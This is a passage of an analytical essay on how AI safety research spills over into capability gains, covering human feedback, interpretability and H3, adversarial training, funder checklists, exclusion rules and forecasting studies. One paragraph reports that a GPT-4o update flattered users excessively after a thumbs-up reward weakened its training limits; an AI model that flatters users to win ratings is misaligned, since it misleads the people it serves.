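Christiano was sure that someone would have used human feedback once it mattered commercially. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good anyway. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety. He added that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other capability-focused laboratory to have set up the technique in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

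DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback in 2022, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI and helped lead the work. So the known alternatives came largely from one circle of people. If one of them had dropped out, the replacement lag would probably have been short. If the whole circle had stayed away from the idea, the lag could have been much longer, and that longer lag is the relevant one for a funder of safety research as a field.

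#### From investment to speed

Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, counting spending inside large companies. His $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of that, which Christiano accepted as plausible once he understood how broad the definition was. They still disagreed about the money's effect. Habryka thought it would go much more directly towards advanced AI than the average dollar, and guessed that this made it three to five times as effective. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Microsoft and Google, and from his expectation that early investment would attract more.

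Another participant thought the total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. The same $10 billion would then be 20 per cent of their spending. A smaller total makes the added money more important, but also makes it harder to believe that one product was responsible for so much of the spending.

Christiano objected that if one credited every important event as generously as ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than total investment. This is a useful check, but effects that depend on one another can add up to more than the total. If a company needs both its founders, the counterfactual effect of each is the whole company. Christiano also noted that independent influences can each have a large effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences of $10 billion each could account for all the variation, because their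 squares add up (100 × 10² = 100²).

Christiano expected that, without ChatGPT, people would have noticed the progress in language models by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the wave of investment forward by no more than 15 weeks, a rough limit that neither he nor Habryka calculated. AI itself would have sped up by less, because progress also depends on research and chips that were already on the way. The top of Habryka's range therefore looks too high for the release of ChatGPT alone. The limit doesn't apply to human feedback as a technique, because OpenAI used it on GPT-4 too.

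Christiano also argued that slower progress in 2023 would have led to faster progress later. Without useful chatbots, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then suddenly invested when they realised their mistake. He expected this catch-up to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. Like replacement, it would reduce how much sooner distant levels of capability arrive by more than it would for near ones.

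### Human feedback since 2023

Developers still train models on preferences, but they now combine this with rewards that need no human judgement. DeepSeek trained R1 with automatic checks of its answers to mathematics and programming problems. It later used reward models based on preferences to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. Human feedback had become one part of a larger training process, and the biggest capability gains came from other parts.

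Some of those gains may still be spillover from human feedback. Christiano recalls that the early projects had to build a lot of infrastructure for training large language models. InstructGPT's third step used an algorithm called PPO, and DeepSeek trained R1 with a variant of it. PPO came from general research on reinforcement learning, but the work on human feedback gave laboratories years of practice in applying it to language models. The 2023 estimates did not include the effect of that practice. If it brought reasoning models forward by even a few months, it mattered more than anything those estimates did include, but nobody seems to have tried to measure it.

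Adding human feedback to training can make a product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signals that had limited flattery. An estimate of deployability based only on those ratings would have shown an improvement.

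### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

The dispute over human feedback is about the size of the spillover, but researchers long doubted that interpretability had produced any. The clearest recorded case began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study by Anthropic researchers of how language models use earlier parts of a text. The paper described small components, called induction heads, that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

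Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the finding to design a new kind of language model, H3 (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). They wanted an alternative to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares every token in a text with every other. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. State-space models avoid this by carrying a running summary of the text from one token to the next, but they had been worse than transformers at modelling language.

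To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks. In the first, based on induction heads, the model had to produce the token that had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the second, associative recall, it had to produce the value paired with a key. For example, after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2. Existing state-space models did badly on both tasks. The team concluded that these models could not reliably recall a token that followed a particular event, or compare tokens far apart.

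H3 adds both abilities. One memory holds the last few tokens, so the model can detect when a key has just appeared. A second memory can keep the value that followed the key for the rest of the text. The model multiplies each memory's output by signals from the current token, so that a value is stored only after its key and retrieved only when the key appears again.

The table compares the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

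| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, a state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | Not given | Not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | Not given | Not given | 19.6 |

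Here, capability researchers reused an idea from safety research. Fu and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as the source of their approach, and the tasks directly shaped the design of H3. Hyena's designers, who built a successor to H3, also thanked researchers who study the inner workings of transformers.

The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. H3 improved on Gated State Spaces by 3 points of perplexity when neither used attention, but by only 0.2 points when each had two attention layers. Only the versions with attention beat the transformer, so the new layer contributed little to the most useful designs on this test. The replacement lag may also have been short, because researchers had been using associative recall to test memory in neural networks since at least 2016.

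H3 influenced later work. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, H3 closed most of the gap with attention, but its fixed memories were replaced a year later by selectivity. This method, introduced with the Mamba model, lets the input determine what the model remembers. The survey also traces later software for running such models efficiently back to H3, but that part of the project did not draw on induction heads. Mamba's designers kept the induction-head task as a test, and IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, combine Mamba layers with attention. By then, the design included so many other ideas that no one could say how many days the original study had saved.

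The linguist Christopher Potts argues more broadly, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that the study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements in models. One of his examples is the attention sink. The weights that an attention component gives to the tokens must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant to a component, it often puts most of its weight on the first one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, include a learned term that serves the same purpose as the sink by letting each component give little weight to every token.

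The research on attention sinks is a documented case of using knowledge about models' inner workings to improve them, but it isn't clearly capability spillover, because much of it aimed at efficiency rather than safety. Potts wants interpretability researchers to look for ways to turn analysis into better models, while someone worried about spillover would regard success at this as a harm.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

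The H3 case became part of a debate among alignment researchers over whether to publish such work. Those who favour openness argue that alignment is too hard for a few people to solve by sharing private documents. They say publication brings criticism, attracts newcomers and gives academics a reason to work on the subject. Some add that interpretability has produced hardly any lasting capability gains, since most hand-designed structures lose their advantage as models grow.

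Their critics reply that this record may only show how little anyone yet understands about neural networks. Interpretability good enough to detect deception may also be good enough to show developers how to build better models. More people work on capability than on alignment, so capability researchers may be quicker to use new findings. The effects are also likely to vary widely between papers. Many harmless papers therefore provide little reassurance about a later one that explains something fundamental, and nobody can withdraw an idea once it is public.

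The disagreement is partly about how much a new insight helps safety compared with capabilities. If there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more adds little, while the first workable way to detect deception could be extremely valuable. That would favour publishing an insight even if capability researchers used it more often than safety researchers did. But alignment may be so difficult that most individual insights bring it no closer, and publishing them would then mainly advance capabilities.

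Several researchers therefore suggest deciding case by case whether to publish. A method for detecting whether a model represents a particular fact seems less risky than a general theory of how networks store information. Authors can first show a risky result to a few trusted colleagues, then decide whether to post it on a specialist forum or submit it to a conference. This seems sensible, but the H3 case shows its limits. The Anthropic study explained how existing models work and proposed no new one, so its use in H3 would have been hard to foresee.

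None of the three measures would have helped them much. A with-and-without test would have given zero, as it does for any research that only inspects a model. The study did not aim to raise a safety benchmark, so it had no capabilities correlation. It also did not directly improve any product. The spillover became visible only when another team cited the study.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the clearest case of a safety technique that reduces ordinary performance. Image classifiers can make mistakes when someone changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The remedy is to train on such altered pictures. For each picture x with the correct label y, the training looks for the small change δ that does the most damage, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on the altered picture:

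minimise over θ the average of [ max over small δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training of the larger network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under a strong attack |
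|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 42.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 7.9. It also required several times as much computation, because the search for the worst change to each picture took seven steps.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains why such a loss can be unavoidable. Suppose one feature of a picture matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time and an attacker can't alter it. Hundreds of faint patterns together predict the label 99 per cent of the time, but tiny changes can reverse them all. A standard classifier relies on the faint patterns and gets 99 per cent of ordinary pictures right, but almost none under attack. A robust classifier has to ignore them and gets 95 per cent right with or without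 an attack.

A loss of accuracy in one model doesn't slow down AI as a whole, because developers who don't want the loss can leave the technique out. The acceleration is therefore close to zero, not strongly negative. It could even be positive if someone finds a way to use the idea without losing accuracy. Xie and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* by training a network on both ordinary and altered pictures, with separate internal statistics for each kind. This raised one leading classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.7 percentage points. They designed their version more to improve recognition than to resist attacks, so a test of the original technique would not have revealed the gain.

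Whether adversarial training makes a network more deployable depends on how often attacks occur. If a is the share of pictures that an attacker has altered, the adversarially trained network gives more correct answers when 42.3·a is greater than 7.9·(1 − a), or when a is above about 16 per cent. A company that sorts holiday photographs would do better with the standard network. For a filter that blocks forbidden images, a mistake on an altered picture might do ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold to about 2 per cent. A technique with negative direct spillover can therefore still make a system usable in a new market.

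Correlation is the least informative measure for adversarial training, because it varies so much between image-robustness tests that a project could look like pure capability work or the reverse, depending on which test it used.

### The three techniques compared

Each entry below is marked as data or judgement. "Data" means that someone measured the quantity, though not always on current models.

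| Technique | Counterfactual acceleration | Capabilities correlation of the target benchmark | Gain in deployability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | From a few days to several weeks, leaving out later reuse in reasoning models (judgement) | 62 to 92 per cent for people's ratings of chatbots (data) | Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time (data); large effect on revenue and investment (judgement) |
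| Interpretability | Probably small so far, with a chance of a large effect from a fundamental finding (judgement) | None for research that only describes a model | Little direct effect so far (judgement) |
| Adversarial training | Close to zero (judgement, based on measured losses of accuracy) | −42 to 98 per cent, depending on the robustness test (data) | Positive where attacks are common or costly, negative elsewhere (judgement, based on measured accuracy) |

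## What can be estimated before the research is done

The estimates for human feedback, interpretability and adversarial training all rely on events that happened after the research. A funder has to decide before there are any results, and a laboratory or a government may have to decide before anyone outside has used the results.

What a team can know about capability spillover depends on how far along the work is. At the proposal stage, the team has an idea and a budget but no data. A pilot then gives it results from models small enough to train several times. Later it has a finished result that it hasn't yet published. In the years after publication, other people may use the work in ways the team never planned.

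Suppose a team asks a foundation for $400,000 to train a language model to mark the steps of its reasoning that are most likely to be wrong, so that a human overseer can check those steps first. This hypothetical proposal illustrates what the foundation could find out and when.

### What each measure can show at each moment

The capabilities correlation is available as soon as the proposal arrives if the team wants to improve its score on an existing benchmark. For example, if the team plans to use RMS calibration error, the foundation can look up the 20.1 per cent correlation that Ren and colleagues found among chat models. But this figure describes the metric, so it would be the same for every method aimed at that metric.

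A new benchmark has no scores yet, but a similar metric in another field can help with an estimate. Ren and colleagues found that calibration metrics behaved almost the same way in image models and language models. Among image models, accuracy had a 98.5 per cent correlation with the Brier score and a 15.2 per cent correlation with RMS calibration error.

The with-and-without test needs a trained model, so it can't give a result before the pilot. A finished project can give a better result by using larger models and more benchmarks. Years later, developers who adopted the technique could remove it from their own systems and measure the difference, but they would have little reason to publish the results.

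At first, the foundation can only guess at deployability from known obstacles to adoption. Some firms that use AI already doubt the reliability of its output, so a tool that finds doubtful steps would probably have customers. A pilot could measure the change in the failure rate, but detecting a small change takes many tasks. The team would have to try about 1,900 tasks with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 4 per cent, which was enough to make the model profitable in the earlier example.

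Estimating counterfactual acceleration requires forecasting both the gain and the replacement lag. Suppose the foundation's reviewers see a 30 per cent chance that developers could use the marks to achieve a capability gain worth 3.5 months, and otherwise expect no gain. They also think someone else is equally likely to find the method after 6 months or after 24. A model due 12 months after the discovery would be accelerated only if the lag were 24 months, so the expected value is 0.3 × 0.5 × 3.5 months, or about 16 days. The estimate would rise to 53 days if a pilot confirmed the gain, then fall to zero if the team learned that a competitor was about to publish the same method.

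| Measure | Proposal | Small pilot | Finished, unpublished result | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities correlation | Known for an existing benchmark, but describes only the target | The same | The same, or recalculated with newer models | May have changed as models and safety training changed |
| With-and-without test | Forecast only | Direct effect on small models | Direct effect on the largest models the team can use | Effect in systems that adopted the technique, if developers cooperate |
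| Deployability | Guess from known obstacles | Rough change in failure rate | Failure rates on many tasks, and trials with customers | Sales and adoption, mixed with other causes |
| Counterfactual acceleration | Forecast of both gain and lag | Gain partly measured, lag forecast | Gain measured, lag forecast with better evidence | Some reuse visible, lag still an estimate |

### Screening with a checklist

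Most funders have to choose among proposals without a pilot, so they rely on judgement. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika published the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire to help researchers analyse how their own work affects existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Six of its 15 questions concern the balance between safety and capability. Two need a written answer, and the other four are boxes to tick for yes. Here are the six, shortened, with answers for the invented proposal.

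| Question | Answer for the invented proposal | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 9. How does the work improve safety more than general capability? | Overseers find more errors in the same time, while the model's answers stay the same | None |
| 10. How might it speed up general capability? | A developer could have the model redo every marked step, or train it on the steps it got right | None |
| 11. Does it advance tasks that capability researchers already work on? | The team would test its method on mathematics and programming problems | Ticked |
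| 12. Does it help research towards general goals, such as reasoning, planning or efficiency? | Anyone who works on reasoning could use the marks | Ticked |
| 13. Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | Able people make fewer mistakes, but may not know better which of their steps are doubtful | Unclear |
| 14. Does safety improve along with other capabilities, or because of them? | The team would use an existing model and doesn't need a better one | Empty |

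The proposal's seemingly bad score of two or three ticks out of four depends partly on the choice of test data and how strictly the reader applies the questions. The team could avoid the tick for question 11 by testing its method on records of office work instead of mathematics, even though the method and its possible uses would be the same. Question 12's list of general goals includes helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions, so a strict reader could tick that box for almost any work that makes a model more useful.

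The example sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in show how much room there is for judgement. One concerns their earlier work on Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that test whether an AI agent behaves morally. To run the experiments faster, the team had modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. On the sheet, they acknowledge this as a contribution to capability research but leave the box for question 12 empty, because other tools already gave similar speedups. It is reasonable to argue that those tools could have replaced the contribution, but question 12 doesn't mention replacement.

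The sheet for adversarial training mentions that other researchers had used the idea to improve language models, but its boxes are empty too, partly because those improvements were not in the original paper. A completed sheet can therefore describe a spillover route correctly and still have no boxes ticked. All of these examples concern finished papers, whose authors knew much more than an applicant would.

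Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive, and give no rule for combining the answers. Question 10 is probably the most useful for a funder, because its answer can be tested in an experiment. The foundation could fund a pilot to test whether a small model's mathematics score rises more when the model redoes every marked step than when it redoes the same number of randomly chosen steps.

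### Exclusion rules

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, excluded work that increases safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety". Its example of such a metric was accuracy on standard tasks. The call offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million.

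The rule is easy to apply and excludes the clearest cases, such as a more accurate image classifier presented as progress in anomaly detection. But it concerns only how a project improves safety and doesn't limit spillover. A study of models' inner workings would be eligible even if its main use turned out to be designing better models. The invented proposal would also be eligible, whatever developers later did with the marks.

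After a pilot, a funder could use the quantities from the with-and-without test to define "primarily" precisely. A capability gain of ΔC would normally bring a safety gain of β · ΔC, and the rule would exclude a project if that amount were more than half of its total safety gain, ΔS. Method B in the earlier example would be excluded, because 0.70 of its safety gain of 0.80, or 88 per cent, was expected from its capability gain. Method A would pass, with a share of 9 per cent. However, a method with a ΔS of 3 and a ΔC of 2 would also pass, at 47 per cent, despite having twice the spillover of method B. A funder worried about spillover therefore needs a separate limit on ΔC.

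NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. That would probably have kept out most adversarial training, whose direct spillover is usually negative, so the boundaries of a safety programme can be a poor guide to spillover. The call shows how much a funder can influence what applicants report. Every proposal needed four separate sections, on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation, and NSF said it would return incomplete proposals without review. NSF did not require any of these sections to cover effects on capability, but a funder could easily add a section on those effects.

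### How far to trust arguments

Both the checklist and the exclusion rule depend on arguments about what a project will do. Ren and colleagues give reasons to distrust such arguments, at least when they concern benchmarks. On social bias, for example, one could argue that larger models reproduce more of the prejudice in their training data because they imitate it more closely. One could also argue that better models understand racism better, so developers can simply instruct them to avoid it. The correlation doesn't consistently support either argument. It is negative on the ambiguous part of BBQ but 75.6 per cent on Winogender, another test of bias.

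Another argument separates capability, meaning what an AI system can do, from "aimability", meaning how well people can direct it towards a goal. The distinction makes sense, but a reviewer can't rely on it alone to predict how closely an alignment benchmark will follow capability, because scores also depend on the benchmark's questions and how they are marked. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of alignment with people's preferences, follow capability closely, although the distinction would lead a reviewer to expect little connection.

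The same thing could happen with question 13 of the checklist. A reviewer who thought of calibration as knowing one's limits might leave the box empty, which would be right if calibration were measured by RMS calibration error but badly wrong if it were measured by the Brier score.

This evidence is a limited guide to funding, because nobody tested reviewers' forecasts and the correlations describe benchmarks rather than methods. Arguments may be more reliable when they concern a specific mechanism, as in the answer to question 10, because researchers can then test whether the mechanism exists.

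### A rule against any spillover

If judgement is so unreliable, a funder might prefer to reject every project with a visible route to capability gains. Forum users debated this idea in early 2023 under the post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that capability work and alignment work were "almost the same thing".

A participant who had done early work on human feedback rejected that view, because making an AI system smarter sooner does not make it safer at any given level of capability. But they also thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that improves capability. Safety researchers often make progress by solving problems that people have today, which also makes products more valuable. A ban on such work would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

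The participant also offered a rough estimate of what a ban would achieve. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. Even an extra tenth working directly on capability might add only about 3 per cent, because researchers get in one another's way and compute matters more than the number of researchers. With a 1 per cent speedup, a system that was ten years away would arrive about five weeks earlier. These percentages are guesses, and one project could have a large effect even if the average across all safety research is small.

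A defender of strict avoidance replied that many topics don't require the sacrifice, including most work on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors. The defender agreed that the real aim is to improve safety relative to capability, but thought this was a bad rule for everyday decisions. Researchers have strong incentives to build more capable models and can talk themselves into exceptions, and the defender argued that a simple rule to minimise spillover would guard against this.

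The critic and the defender were partly talking about different measures. The critic counted commercial value as spillover, so any robustness research that worked would have some spillover. The defender meant general capability and considered the commercial effect much smaller. Adversarial training would pass a strict rule based on benchmark scores but could fail one based on deployability.

The critic's alternative was to judge a project by a difference:

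value = safety progress − X · acceleration

Here X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. If one project yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration, and another yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, the first is better when 10 − X is greater than 1, which means when X is below 9. A funder who banned spillover would choose the second project at any value of X. So would a funder who ranked projects by the literal ratio of safety to capability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika loosely suggest, because dividing by zero spillover gives an infinite score. Subtracting X times the acceleration from the safety progress is the better rule in principle, but a funder would need a unit of safety progress to use it, and no accepted one exists.

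A strict ban would also be hard to apply, because every with-and-without test has a margin of error and no team can show that its spillover is exactly zero. A team that ran a small, noisy test would be less likely to detect any. The study of induction heads that led to H3 would have passed such a test because it changed no model. The ban would mainly stop research whose spillover is easy to see and would allow research whose effects come through later reuse.

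The critic had more sympathy for a narrower rule against building more capable models just to study their safety problems sooner. Researchers can do that work later, once others have built such models, whereas a permanent ban on spillover would rule out some useful safety work entirely. The narrower rule seems easier to defend, and a funder can apply it to a proposal without forecasting anything.

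### Forecasting the results of experiments

All the other approaches need a forecast, and even experts find it hard to predict whether a method will do what its inventors intend. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked 25 researchers in natural language processing which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers were split into panels of five, one for each of five topics, including alignment, and most had published on their topic. Each panel voted on its pairs, and the majority was right on 48.9 per cent of the 45 pairs, about what chance would give. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the figure to only 60 per cent.

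Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement among reviewers at NeurIPS. The experts' agreement was only slightly above chance, since five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time. The experts spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair and had short summaries instead of full proposals. A review panel that could question the applicants might do better.

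Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and connected it to a search tool for papers. It was right on 64.4 per cent of the same 45 pairs, but the sample is so small that the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Its 77 per cent accuracy on the full test set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence that past results contain patterns a model can learn. It was right 63.6 per cent of the time on unpublished projects, which no model could have seen in training.

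Newer models can make useful forecasts without such training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. They ran the changed programs and asked five models to predict each new score. R² is the share of variation that the predictions and results have in common.

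| Model | R² | Right about the direction of the change | Average actual change for each unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.62 |

The last column is calculated from two figures that Bansal and colleagues report, R² and the slope of the line that gives the average prediction for each actual change. They conclude from the slopes, which run from 0.21 to 0.61, that every model underestimates large changes. That is true of changes that turned out to be large, but a funder has only the prediction, and so needs the average actual change for each unit predicted, which is R² divided by the slope. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80, so a funder should reduce the model's forecasts by about a fifth. A cautious forecaster will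 underestimate the rare big successes, which matter most for spillover.

Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for identifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. The three strongest models predicted less well from only a description of the idea, without the code, although for two of them the difference was within the margin of error. A proposal usually contains only the description. Bansal and colleagues also requested that half of the changes make the score worse. This may have made it easier to guess whether a change would help or hurt than it would be for real proposals, which are all meant to improve the score.

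These studies measure forecasts of the intended result. A funder concerned about spillover wants to forecast a side effect, which may not appear in the proposal. Researchers could test such forecasts on finished safety projects by showing forecasters the original proposals and comparing their predictions with the results of with-and-without tests. This would require many projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) drew 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards, but no comparable collection exists for the side effects of safety techniques.

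### What a pilot adds

Results from a few real experiments can improve a forecast more than a better forecaster can. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research set-ups and asked a language model to predict which changes would help most. Across five set-ups, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the results was 0.51 without records of earlier experiments and 0.77 with records from the same set-up. In one set-up where they compared 13 language models, the weakest model with records ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest model without them.

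Even a modest number of experiments helped. With 34 records from a set-up that trained a model to write code, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.62. But such pilots can take a lot of computation, since each experiment in that set-up took about 400 processor-hours.

Records from other set-ups helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison, and they could be misleading. For example, one proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other set-ups, so a simple statistical method that relied on those results predicted an improvement of 0.018 on a measure of how well a model predicts text. Performance on that measure instead worsened by 0.036, because the set-up already used Muon and had less to gain. A language model that had no records but could read a description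 of the set-up predicted this result almost exactly.

A safety pilot can go wrong in the same way if a team adds its technique to a plain model, because any gain may be one that every leading developer already gets by other means. The pilot's training should therefore resemble a current developer's as closely as the budget allows.

Differences in model size are harder to account for. In the five set-ups where Wang and colleagues tested records from elsewhere, the models had 100 to 190 million parameters, so we can't tell from the study whether the results hold for models thousands of times larger. A technique's advantage can grow with compute, as the transformer's did. A team can check for this by running its pilot at several model sizes, but the error increases quickly as the team extrapolates to larger models.

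Suppose the team measures a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 at each of three model sizes, each using ten times the compute of the last, and each measurement is accurate to within about 10 per cent. The gain looks constant, but if the team fits a straight line to the logarithms and extends it to a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest, the 95 per cent range for the gain is 1.13 to 1.99. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that range is equivalent to 1.1 to 6 months of growth. The range would be wider still if the true relationship were not a straight line.

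A pilot that finds no gain can also mislead. A small model may judge its own reasoning so poorly that it marks steps as wrong practically at random, and redoing those steps won't help. A larger model might mark its errors accurately and gain a lot from redoing them. The foundation could reduce its estimate of acceleration to zero only if the small model marked its errors accurately and still gained nothing.

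Pilots on small models are most reliable for predicting the gain in a large model when the gain is similar at several model sizes, the small models are trained much like the large one, and they already have the ability that the technique uses. They are least reliable for techniques that depend on abilities found only in the most capable models, including some that safety researchers most want to develop.

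### Forecasting the lag

No pilot measures the replacement lag, but a funder could look for signs that other people are close to the same idea. It could give many AI agents the recent papers in a field, without the proposal, and count how many suggest the same method. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the work of human researchers in the same areas. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at finding the concrete approaches, and they remained well below the human level even with up to 17 times as many agents. If several agents suggested the invented team's method, the lag would probably be short, but the funder would learn much less if none did, because human researchers pursue many approaches that the agents miss.

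Estimates based on past rates of discovery may also overstate future lags as AI takes over more research. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well 20 models and 24 human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions from them on eight AI research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, exceeded the expert baseline, and a measure of how efficiently the best models use compute had doubled every three months since December 2025. But the problems were small and chosen in advance by the organisers. A safety technique with an unexpected capability benefit may have a long lag because nobody else has chosen to work on the same problem, and better experiments would shorten that lag only once someone did.

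### Deciding whether to share finished work

A government considering whether to share a safety technique with a rival usually already has the finished technique. If the hypothetical team had succeeded, the government could ask developers to run the with-and-without test on their best models, once with the marks alone and once with a model that redoes the marked steps. It could measure failure rates on thousands of tasks instead of guessing from surveys. It could also search the rival's papers and products for an equivalent method, since sharing adds little if the rival already has one.

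The government could go further and ask a few capability researchers to spend a month, in confidence, trying to build a better model with the technique. This would be a much stronger version of question 10, because people with the right skills would be looking for the spillover and would have to make it work. It would take some of their time and carry a small risk of a leak.

Such a trial would mostly find uses that need only existing methods. Fu and colleagues could use the research on induction heads because they were already trying to learn why state-space models were bad at language. A group working on another problem might have studied the same paper for a month and found no use for it. If a rival later finds a use that the trial missed, the government cannot take back a training method it has already shared. It can limit this risk by sharing test results or a working tool and keeping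 the method secret, but the rival would then find it harder to check or improve the technique.
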